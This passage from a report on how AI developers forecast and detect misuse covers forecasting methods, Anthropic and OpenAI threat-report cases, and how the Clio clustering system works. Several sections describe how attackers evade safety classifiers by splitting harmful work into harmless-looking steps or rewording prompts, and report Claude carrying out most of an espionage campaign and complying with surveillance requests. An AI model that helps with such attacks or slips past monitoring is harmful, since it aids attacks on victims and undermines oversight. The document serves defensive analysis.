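The adjustment makes each investigator's probabilities add up to 1 while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. The totals for Investigators 1 and 2 are each 0.3 too high, so it subtracts 0.1 from each of their three numbers. (If that made a number negative, the calculation would need an extra step.) Investigator 3's numbers need no adjustment. The last row is the plain average of each column of adjusted numbers. For fraud, it is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.47.

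Adjusting the numbers never worsens the Brier score. If the accounts belong to a fraud group, Investigator 1's score improves from 0.41 to 0.38, and it would improve by the same 0.03 under either of the other explanations. Averaging, however, can produce a worse score than an individual investigator's. The average scores 0.43, which is better than the three investigators' mean score of 0.49 but much worse than Investigator 3's 0.14, though the team didn't know in advance to trust Investigator 3.

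When Mandel and colleagues gave random numbers the same treatment, the error fell by an amount comparable to the 61 per cent for real analysts, so most of the gain from averaging came from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging also helped the real analysts put the tribes in the right order, which it did not do for random numbers. Beyond three analysts, each additional one made no significant difference, so a small team may get most of the benefit. The researchers measured error against a formula's answer to an invented problem, not against real events.

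Averaging forecasts works best when people make different mistakes. If all three investigators wrongly believe that payment fraud needs a person at every step, averaging their forecasts won't correct the error.

### Why new misuse is harder to forecast

Forecasting can warn of a new kind of misuse only if someone thinks to ask about it. In the tournaments, American intelligence agencies supplied the questions, and volunteers only had to answer them. A developer's investigators would have to write their own, and they will not ask how likely a certain kind of fraud is if they have never imagined it. ACH has the same weakness, because it can rank only the explanations that somebody has listed.

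Rare events also give forecasters little feedback. Mandel and Barnes's figures imply that either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the events in their study happened, so the Canadian analysts' good record comes from events that were not rare. Suppose a misuse team considers ten new patterns a year, and one investigator gives each a 2 per cent chance of becoming serious while another gives each 10 per cent. If the first is right, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten becomes serious. If the second is right, the chance is still 35 per cent. A quiet year therefore favours the first investigator by little more than 2 to 1, and the team would need several years of records to tell with any confidence who was better calibrated.

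The Brier score does not help much here, because it barely penalises people who ignore small risks. If 2 per cent of patterns become serious, an investigator who always says 0 will average 0.040, barely worse than the 0.039 for one who always says 2 per cent. Mellers and colleagues also checked their results with a logarithmic score, which penalises extreme overconfidence more severely. Anyone who says 0 per cent for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. A misuse team could use the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score.

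The third difficulty is that the training teaches people to start from past frequencies, which can mislead when abilities change quickly. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a non-profit association, used a statistical model of historical records to forecast how many software vulnerabilities would be disclosed that year. Its central estimate was about 59,000, with a 90 per cent interval from about 30,000 to 118,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By June the association had raised its estimate by about 11 per cent, to about 66,000, mostly because AI tools had become good at finding flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

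A team that forecasts fraud from last year's cases could make the same error, although discovering a vulnerability is not itself misuse. The team should plan for the whole interval, not only the central estimate. The top of the February interval was about twice the central estimate of 59,000 vulnerabilities, so anyone who planned only for 59,000 ignored an outcome the forecast had allowed for.

### How forecasts of AI misuse have fared

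The public record is short, and the forecasts that look best are not very informative. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 1, 2026. The final combined forecast from 67 participants was 4 per cent, and no such attack happened, which gives an excellent Brier score of 0.003. But that was the last forecast before the question closed, when hardly any time was left for an attack.

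The question also excluded pure espionage and attacks that defenders blocked. If a state had used AI to break into dozens of networks and quietly steal from them, the question would still have resolved as no. An earlier question, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), had a deadline at the end of 2024. Its forecast ended at 0.4 per cent, and it also resolved as no.

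Forecasts of what models could do were less successful. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. They expected the best model to score 62 per cent on a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks by the end of 2025, but the best score was 82 per cent. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. The median forecast was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.52, about the same as forecasting 50 per cent each time. The 30 per cent forecast was clearly too low, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill, and a company's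 risk level does not measure how much misuse occurs.

A laboratory trial surprised people in the other direction. In mid-2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic molecular biology tasks. One group had only the internet, while the other also had language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

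| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The small difference between the two groups of novices could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters came closer than virologists, which suggests that a fraud specialist may not be the best person to forecast fraud. Only 17 virologists took part, though, so the ranking is tentative.

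These results are compatible. People underestimated how well models would do on tests but overestimated how much models would help a beginner in a laboratory. An investigator could make both errors about the same fraud by underestimating what a new model can do and then assuming that every fraudster will immediately know how to use it. It therefore makes sense to forecast what a model can do separately from how well people will be able to use it.

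Other forecasts compare possible futures, and most are hard to score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3 per cent annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5 per cent if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to match the team until after 2030, although one already had. With safeguards that included screening customers and orders for suspicious requests, forecasters thought the risk would fall back nearly to where it started, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Such comparisons can help people choose between safeguards, but nobody will be able to check the 0.3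 per cent estimate, because an event with that annual chance happens about once in 330 years.

The outcomes of a more testable set of forecasts are not yet known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the two figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. These forecasts are useful as strategic warning because they suggest how fast a fraud team might need to grow. However, they don't identify which kind of fraud will cause the losses, and the total includes crimes that involve no AI.

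### Turning a worry into questions

Forecasting is likely to be most useful to a misuse team when combined with techniques that help people think of possibilities. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) make this case for American intelligence agencies in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May. They want analysts to add probabilities and well-designed questions to scenario planning, red teams and other structured techniques, without replacing any of them. Their argument is about how the methods fit together and doesn't settle whether the combination is more accurate than forecasting alone.

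fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong evidence for training and selecting forecasters but little for scenario methods, mainly because few people have evaluated them. A developer still needs some way to come up with questions for forecasters, and writing scenarios is one way to do that.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how to turn a broad concern into specific questions. A team writes down the concern, lists the drivers that would push it one way or the other, and picks measurable signals for each driver. It then writes a question about each signal, so that events can prove a forecast wrong. For example, investigators worried that "payment fraud will soon run without people" might write these questions in January.

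| Driver | Question | Who or what decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models become able to do it | In the company's February test, will any model complete more than half of the practice conversations without human help? | The testing team's score |
| Fraudsters start doing it | By March 31, will investigators confirm a fraud group that ran for seven days without a person stepping in? | Two investigators, working separately from the account records |
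| The practice spreads | Of the fraud groups that the company bans in March, will more than 5 per cent have held over 20 conversations at once? | A count from the account records |
| Other people see it | By March 31, will another AI company or a national police force publish such a case? | The published report |

All four questions have a deadline, a threshold and a named way to settle them. This precision makes forecasts easier to score. About 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes examined were too vague to score cleanly, and another group of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Including earlier counts in a question also helps. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked how many victims ransomware gangs would list in August 2025, it named the report that would decide the answer and gave the totals for the three previous Augusts.

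Short deadlines also produce feedback sooner. Four questions a quarter would give the team 16 scores in a year, some for fairly common events. A bad record on the common events would be a reason to distrust the team's guesses about rarer ones, though a good record would not prove that it can forecast a fraud nobody has seen.

As with brainstorming, each investigator should write down a probability before any discussion. They can then exchange reasons, revise their numbers and average them. The fp21 review found that people forecast better when they know someone will score their accuracy, so the team should keep the scores.

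An unexpected answer to a forecasting question may be more useful than a good accuracy score. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, recommends revisiting the original scenarios whenever an answer contradicts a key assumption. If the investigators gave the second question in the table a 5 per cent chance and then confirmed a case, they should rewrite their other questions and stop treating small fraud groups as a minor problem. The paper also suggests choosing questions by how much the answer would change people's minds. A question about whether fraudsters' messages will become more polite would be easy to settle, but the answer would not affect what the investigators believe.

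Better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions, and the fp21 review warns that policymakers often ignore predictions. Interest in forecasting can also fade. RAND closed its public forecasting programme after 409 questions, 298 of them scored, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. A small set of questions that managers want answered would probably last longer than a large tournament.

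A misuse team's work can also change the outcomes it forecasts, a problem the tournament organisers mostly avoided. If the team forecasts a rise in automated fraud and the company tightens its safeguards in response, the rise may not happen, and a good forecast can score badly because of this warning paradox. The team can reduce the problem by forecasting attempted as well as successful frauds, and by recording any change in safeguards next to the score.

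The answer "no" is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that nobody found a case. Suppose investigators discover in May that a fraud group had been running without people since February. "No" was still the right answer to the second question, which was only whether they would confirm a case by March 31. The team should keep the score unchanged but record the discovery next to it, because anyone who gave a low probability may have been wrong about what fraudsters were doing, despite being right about what investigators would find.

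## How do AI developers find misuse now?

When a misuse team forecasts whether it will confirm a new kind of fraud by March 31, it is partly forecasting its own work, because the result depends on which leads reach its investigators and how much of the misuse they can see. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough cases to show where some of their leads come from, but very little about how long the misuse went on before anyone noticed.

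### Where leads come from

AI developers get leads on misuse from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and open sources. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how some of these work in practice.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. It also blocked all the related exchanges. Anthropic still investigated, because the content was worrying and the work was to take place at a military research institute. It traced the requests to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

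Two other cases came from outside tips. In one, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic that was producing daily pro-Russian material for a radio station. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic rated the campaign's reach at four on a six-point scale, the highest rating it gave any influence operation in the report. Knowing who had created and funded the radio station helped in recognising the campaign, but an account's records would not normally show that information.

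The second tip came from OpenAI and was about people in Kenya who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then found an account on its own service that was producing fake grassroots political posts. In October 2025, OpenAI in turn credited an Anthropic report with helping it connect an influence operation on Claude to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

OpenAI's investigators also compare ChatGPT accounts with what security companies publish. In one case, someone had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Investigators also learn about misuse by chance, as when a group of scammers texted one of them. The investigator could then watch on WhatsApp as half a dozen fake investors chatted with each other to impress their target. The group's ChatGPT records would have shown the drafts but not necessarily this conversation.

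Investigators also search for misuse without a tip. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. OpenAI uses AI to help detect misuse, and Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by subject without anyone choosing the subjects first.

An AI developer can sometimes see misuse before anyone else does. For example, it may see people planning a propaganda campaign, which a social media company usually notices once the posts are circulating. However, the developer can't see what happens to material after it leaves its service, or material that was made elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted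 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI could therefore have seen only part of the operation in ChatGPT's records.

### How long the misuse had lasted

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had described over 40 networks by October 2025. It arranges its hacking cases under four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the models produced) and impact. This format helps other investigators recognise the same people, but none of the headings obviously covers when the misuse began or how OpenAI discovered it.

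Anthropic's September 2026 report is only slightly more informative. It describes 37 cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, not counting seven Chinese AI companies' efforts to copy Claude's abilities. The table lists everything the report discloses about how Anthropic found each case and how long the misuse lasted.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | Information about timing |
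|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda, Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | None |
| Fake grassroots posts, Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | None |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Classifier blocked a request | Start not given; operator returned within days of the ban |
| Election manipulation, Malaysia | "Internal detections" | None |
| Russian state media, four accounts | "Internal detections" | None |
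| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Existing investigations in the region | Signs of coordination on September 11, 2025 |
| Four influence operations linked to Iran's government, an Iranian opposition group, Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates | Internal investigations | None |
| Software for a drone swarm, Russia | Internal investigations | Began in mid-May 2026; end not given |
| Three other weapons projects, Yemen and China | Internal investigations | None |
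| Data theft by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group | Not given | One stolen key used for about three weeks |
| Lone activist hacking European political groups | Not given | Ran for a month on stolen keys |
| Thefts from AI companies | Not given | One campaign against about 30 companies took about four days |
| Bird flu researcher | Not given | Several weeks |
| Reseller with more than a dozen customers | Not given | Heavy use over a matter of days |
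| **The other 18 cases** | **Not given** | **None** |

For 18 of the 37 cases, including all ten surveillance cases, Anthropic discloses neither how it found the misuse nor how long it lasted. A few of these do mention a date, such as when somebody was banned, or the length of the period that Anthropic measured. Anthropic discloses something about how it found 14 cases, but only three of these descriptions identify what prompted it to look: the two tips and the blocked request. A description such as "internal investigations" does not explain why Anthropic began investigating.

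None of the 37 cases includes how long the misuse went undetected. The activist's campaign ran for a month, but Anthropic may have recognised it in the first week or the last. The drone project comes closest, since it began in mid-May and Anthropic had disrupted it by the end of August, so detection took at most about 15 weeks.

An exact detection date would help explain the delay in stopping the French network. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the network's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. If investigators noticed this that day, the response was slow, because the report covers only disruptions from December onwards and so at least 11 weeks passed before the company shut down the operation. If they noticed it only later, when looking back, the detection was slow. These problems need different remedies. The network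 had published at least 8,913 articles by the end. Anthropic describes the disruption as early because few real people had engaged with the articles. This is a fair judgement about harm, but it does not mean that the network was detected quickly.

Developers have good reason to be vague about how they detect misuse, because the details would help future offenders hide. Dates are less sensitive. For each case, a developer could publish the week when the misuse began, when an automated tool first flagged it, when an investigator recognized it and when the user was banned. A long gap before the first flag would suggest that the detection tools were missing something, while a long gap between the flag and recognition would suggest that nobody had understood the flag or passed it on. If these dates would reveal too much about individual cases, the developer could publish the median gaps for a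 year.

### From old playbooks to automated attacks

Public reports give enough dates to trace how one misuse pattern developed. In June 2025 Anthropic identified an attacker who used Claude in break-ins that people still closely directed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September the company detected the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, run by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

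Each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group was making several requests a second, faster than anyone could type. This resembles the invented indicator of an account that holds more conversations than a person could follow, although Anthropic cites the speed as proof that the attack was automated, not as what first led to its detection. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It published the case in November but did not disclose when the campaign started, so the detection lag is unknown here too.

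OpenAI had published a more reassuring assessment on October 7, saying that it continued to see attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and had found no evidence that its models gave them new offensive abilities. According to Scripps News, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

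By then, Anthropic had known about GTG-1002 for about three weeks. It notified "industry partners" but did not say which ones or when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew. But OpenAI was describing its own service, and its conclusion matched the hacking cases it published. In one case, a Russian-speaking developer asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and apparently assembled them elsewhere, and OpenAI's models did not run the attack.

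In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". These actors included state spies, criminals seeking money and a lone activist who broke into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Anyone can now get free software that automates much of the same work.

### A warning given or missed?

Anthropic's November 2025 report gave a strategic warning that the techniques would spread and that less experienced groups might carry out large attacks. Within ten months, the company had cases of both. The public warning was correct, but it was easy to get right because it gave no date and no measure of how far the techniques would spread. A prediction such as "by June 2026, we will ban at least one person working alone who has run an automated attack on ten or more organisations" would have better helped defenders judge how quickly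 to prepare.

Anthropic had already underestimated how quickly the abilities it saw in June 2025 would develop. It had expected them to develop further, but wrote that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale".

The evidence also points to failures of tactical warning, as defined here, even though the strategic warning was sound. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 too late to prevent the first harm to the organisations it broke into. The same is probably true of the activist's 14 victims, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone warned them beforehand. These failures were not necessarily Anthropic's fault, because the victims' own defences also failed and an AI developer may not be able to identify a target in time. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began testing systems to detect automated attacks earlier. Outsiders would need to know the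 detection lags to tell whether these changes made the company any faster.

OpenAI's October assessment was accurate about what OpenAI had seen, but it could have encouraged a mistaken prevailing assumption in readers who took it as a description of all AI misuse. It also drew attention to new abilities, which turned out to be a poor sign of what was changing. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available tools, and none of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The change was in how much of the labour people could hand over to a model. An investigator looking only for new techniques could therefore have missed the whole shift from assisted to automated attacks.

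The spread of automated attacks may look faster than it was. After November 2025, Anthropic knew what to look for and had better tools for finding it, so it would probably have found more of these attacks even if their number had stayed the same. The cases are good evidence that very different kinds of people now work this way, but they don't show how many do.

### Judging which actors are dangerous

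Investigators cannot look closely at every hacker they ban, so they need a way to decide who matters most. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested several common rules of thumb on the 832 banned hacking accounts mentioned earlier, from March 2025 to March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

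The score adds up three components: the kind of actor, how much the model contributed to the harm they sought, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the components because multiplying them, as traditional formulas do, makes the whole score zero if any one is zero. For example, if an inexperienced user accidentally produced working malware, a multiplied score would be zero because the user had no malicious intent. The company would still want to know that its model had produced malware.

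The rules of thumb predicted risk poorly. The number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 once the researchers had removed skill from the score. Whether people used Claude through the chat interface, a coding tool or their own software also made no clear difference.

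GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many, and several low-risk actors used more. A team that ranked accounts by number of techniques would not have put GTG-1002, the most dangerous group it had seen, at the top.

What people did with the model was more informative. The strongest marker of a high score was using AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The 54 actors who did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Most of the others used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious code. GTG-1002 stood out even from other high-risk actors because it had connected many stages of an attack so that the model could carry them out with little supervision, which is not listed in the catalogue of techniques.

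The study also shows that a familiar measure, the median number of techniques, can miss a change in risk. The share of actors with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, while the median number of techniques was 16 in both periods. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

These results depend on a score that Anthropic designed. It measures how concerning a case is, not how much damage the actor did, and nobody has checked it against a count of victims. It may also favour the study's main conclusion. Cases score higher when the model contributed a lot to the harm, so people who used Claude inside a victim's network would tend to score highly for that reason alone. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse, so it can't show how they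 differed from accounts it didn't catch.

Useful markers may also stop working. Guru and colleagues expect work inside victims' networks to become so common that it no longer distinguishes the most dangerous actors. A team that uses it as an indicator should therefore check every few months whether it still separates serious cases from minor ones.

### Stolen keys, resellers and local models

All the methods described so far depend on the developer seeing the misuse and connecting it to someone. Three common arrangements make this difficult.

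An API key works like a password, letting a customer's software use the model. If a criminal steals one, the criminal's requests appear to come from the customer. Anthropic notes that thieves can sell the key, use computing at the victim's expense, and hide behind the customer's identity. The keys in its cases came from customers' systems, not its own. The suspected ShinyHunters member used one for about three weeks to attack several other organisations. The account belonged to a real company and presumably had a history of ordinary use, so an investigator who looked up its owner would have found nothing suspicious. The customer may be better placed to notice, if only because of an unexpected bill.

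Resellers, who buy or steal access and sell it on, make misuse harder to find because many people can use one account. Their customers are often in countries where the developer does not operate. One reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Comparing such an account's behaviour with its usual pattern is not much use, because the pattern combines the activity of many different people. Bans don't stop misuse for long either. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

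Resale occasionally lets a developer see activity it would otherwise have missed. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person. This user had not chosen to use Claude and did not know that Anthropic could see the request.

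In the third arrangement, the model runs on the user's own computers, where no developer can see what it does. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished system runs on local models and still works. Earlier detection would have mattered much more here than in a case where the offender needs the developer's model every day.

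Some people also send part of their work to another company's model. After Anthropic banned them, the operators of the platform for virus researchers did this with the requests that Claude was likely to refuse. If Anthropic saw fewer dangerous requests, that could mean that the researchers had given up or that they were using another model. Similarly, if the 20 accounts in the invented payment fraud suddenly stop sending requests, the fraudsters may have stopped, bought access through a reseller or moved to a local model. An investigator who closes the case should record which of these explanations the evidence supports, because a later report from a victim could show that the fraud never stopped.

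### The cases nobody publishes

Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what some people have tried, but readers can't infer from ten surveillance cases and one fraud case that surveillance is ten times as common.

Companies also decide which of their failures to disclose. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Other cases become public without the company choosing to disclose them, as when journalists reported that OpenAI had banned the account of the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the shooting.

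The absence of cases is also hard to interpret. None of the 37 cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because their safeguards are stronger. The bird flu researcher worked only with older, weaker models because classifiers blocked such requests on the better ones. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to models with weaker safeguards. But there would also be no reported cases if misuse of Fable had gone undetected.

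Even if a developer reported every case it knew about honestly, detection would look faster than it is. Suppose ten frauds begin in January. By the end of June the developer has found six of them, each after four weeks, and reports an average detection lag of four weeks. The other four have been running for nearly six months and are not included in the average. If the developer finds them the following January, the true average for all ten will be about 23 weeks.

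A developer can use outside tips to estimate roughly how much misuse it is missing. Suppose it has found 60 influence operations by itself, and journalists and other companies then report ten that used its model. If it already knew about six of those ten, it is probably finding about 60 per cent of such operations, so there would be about 100 in total, of which it missed 40. The estimate assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover any operation. They mostly notice the ones that reach the public, and these may also be easier for the developer to find, so the true number of misses could be much higher. The method would work worst for cases like the Malian surveillance system, which its operators have strong reasons to keep secret. Still, it requires only that someone check each tip against existing cases before opening a new one, and record whether the operation was already known.

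## How can a developer notice misuse it has no category for?

An outside tip can reveal misuse that a developer missed, but often only after the harm has begun. To find a new kind of misuse earlier, staff have to examine what people are doing without knowing what they are looking for. Classifiers are of limited use for this because they sort activity into predefined categories.

### What classifiers miss

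A classifier trained on labelled examples of spam, malware and stolen identities will give a new fraud a high score only if it resembles those examples. A fraud that uses polite reminders about overdue payments would probably get a low score, because the reminders mostly resemble office work.

Classifiers can sometimes recognise harm on unfamiliar subjects. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that left four risk topics out of a classifier's training data. The classifier did about as well on three of them as if it had been trained on every topic, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violation, fell to 62 per cent. New wording can be harder for classifiers than new subjects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports tests of ten public classifiers on newly written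 prompts. One classifier's accuracy fell from 91 to 34 per cent, though the least affected lost only 6.5 percentage points.

Every unsafe prompt in those tests was unsafe by itself. Misuse is harder to recognise when each request looks harmless and only the combination does damage. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested public safety classifiers on harmful tasks divided into steps. None flagged more than 5 per cent of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged 27 per cent after seeing all the steps. Three sizes of one classifier did almost equally well, which suggests that the training examples limited them more than the models' ability did.

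Combining evidence over time should help, but developers still need categories. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that adds up what one user has obtained over many sessions, then compares the total with a list of harms that experts wrote beforehand.

### Facebook in 2016

People can be limited by their categories too, as Facebook's security staff were before the 2016 US presidential election. They knew Russian state hackers well and already monitored for that kind of threat. Colin Stretch, the company's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2017 that the staff had caught accounts linked to Russian military intelligence targeting employees of the main American political parties. They warned the people most at risk and reported the activity to law enforcement.

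Meanwhile the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, was running Facebook pages that posed as American activist groups. It used ordinary accounts, posts and advertisements, and did not need to hack anyone. The company was already publicly known, because *The New York Times Magazine* had published a long article about it in June 2015.

In April 2017 Facebook's paper *Information Operations and Facebook* explained that the company had widened its security work beyond hacking, spam and scams to include covert manipulation of political debate. Facebook had the right category by then, but in July a spokesperson still said that the company had seen no evidence of Russians buying advertisements in connection with the election. On September 6 Facebook announced that it had found about 3,000, bought for about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017 through some 470 connected accounts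 and pages. Counting from the first one, Facebook took about two years to detect the advertisements.

Most of the advertisements dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights, as many genuine American pages did, and did not mention the election or a candidate. Some of the buyers paid in roubles, and Stretch conceded that Facebook should have noticed. But those payments stand out more in hindsight, because Facebook also had many legitimate Russian customers. A better check on advertisements would have caught only part of the campaign. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that paid advertisements were not central to it, and Stretch estimated that the pages' unpaid posts might have reached 126 million people.

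Investigators could recognise the campaign once they asked which accounts belonged together and who was behind them. Reviewing each post against the rules would not have answered either question.

### How Clio works

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations without preset subjects, dates from December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps.

1. Extract features. Software records simple facts about each conversation, such as its length. Claude also answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names. One answer might be "The user asked for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice."
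2. Group similar conversations. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A method called *k*-means then sorts the lists into *k* groups. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Staff choose *k*, which can be many thousands.
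3. Describe each group. Claude reads 50 answers from the group and the 50 closest answers outside it, then writes a title and a description that tell them apart.
4. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy. Claude places them under broader and broader headings, with a few dozen at the top.
5. Inspect the result. Analysts browse a map or a tree of the groups, which they can colour by size, growth, language or how worrying Claude finds the conversations.

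In 2024 it cost about $49 to process 100,000 conversations this way.

The main accuracy test used 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. It sorted 84 per cent correctly in a second set, which covered harmful subjects and had 18 categories. People who checked individual steps by hand judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly belong in their group.

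These are good results, but they do not show that Clio can discover a new kind of misuse. In the main test, the researchers gave Clio the correct broad categories and asked it to sort its small groups into them. The categories also averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so nothing in the test was rare. When Clio had to invent its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under a heading that also covered technology problems, and an analyst looking for propaganda might not look there.

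### What Anthropic used it for

Clio's clearest success was against coordinated abuse. In late September 2024, it revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). The accounts were an automated spam network, and the company removed them. Clio also exposed accounts that used the same complex prompt to produce sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

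Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff examined a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. They used what they found to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts. In the months before that year's US election they did the same with conversations about American politics. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited, so they mainly found more of a known problem.

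The third use was to check the classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged its conversations. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The comparison treats Claude's rating as correct, so it cannot reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

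Tamkin and colleagues describe other limits. Claude may misread slang or sarcasm, and Clio cannot establish what a user intends or what happens outside the conversation. Misuse may also be present even when Clio finds none. They write that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as one extreme case of misuse. For these reasons, Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a group.

### Privacy and inspection

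Clio has two versions with very different privacy protections. The research version hides conversations from analysts, drops any group with too few people in it, and has Claude check the descriptions for private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10 per cent of the conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The checker had been 98 per cent accurate on a separate test.

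The version for safety work has no minimum group size and skips the final check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Its privacy depends on restricting who has access. Early warning requires this version because a minimum group size would remove a new fraud with five accounts.

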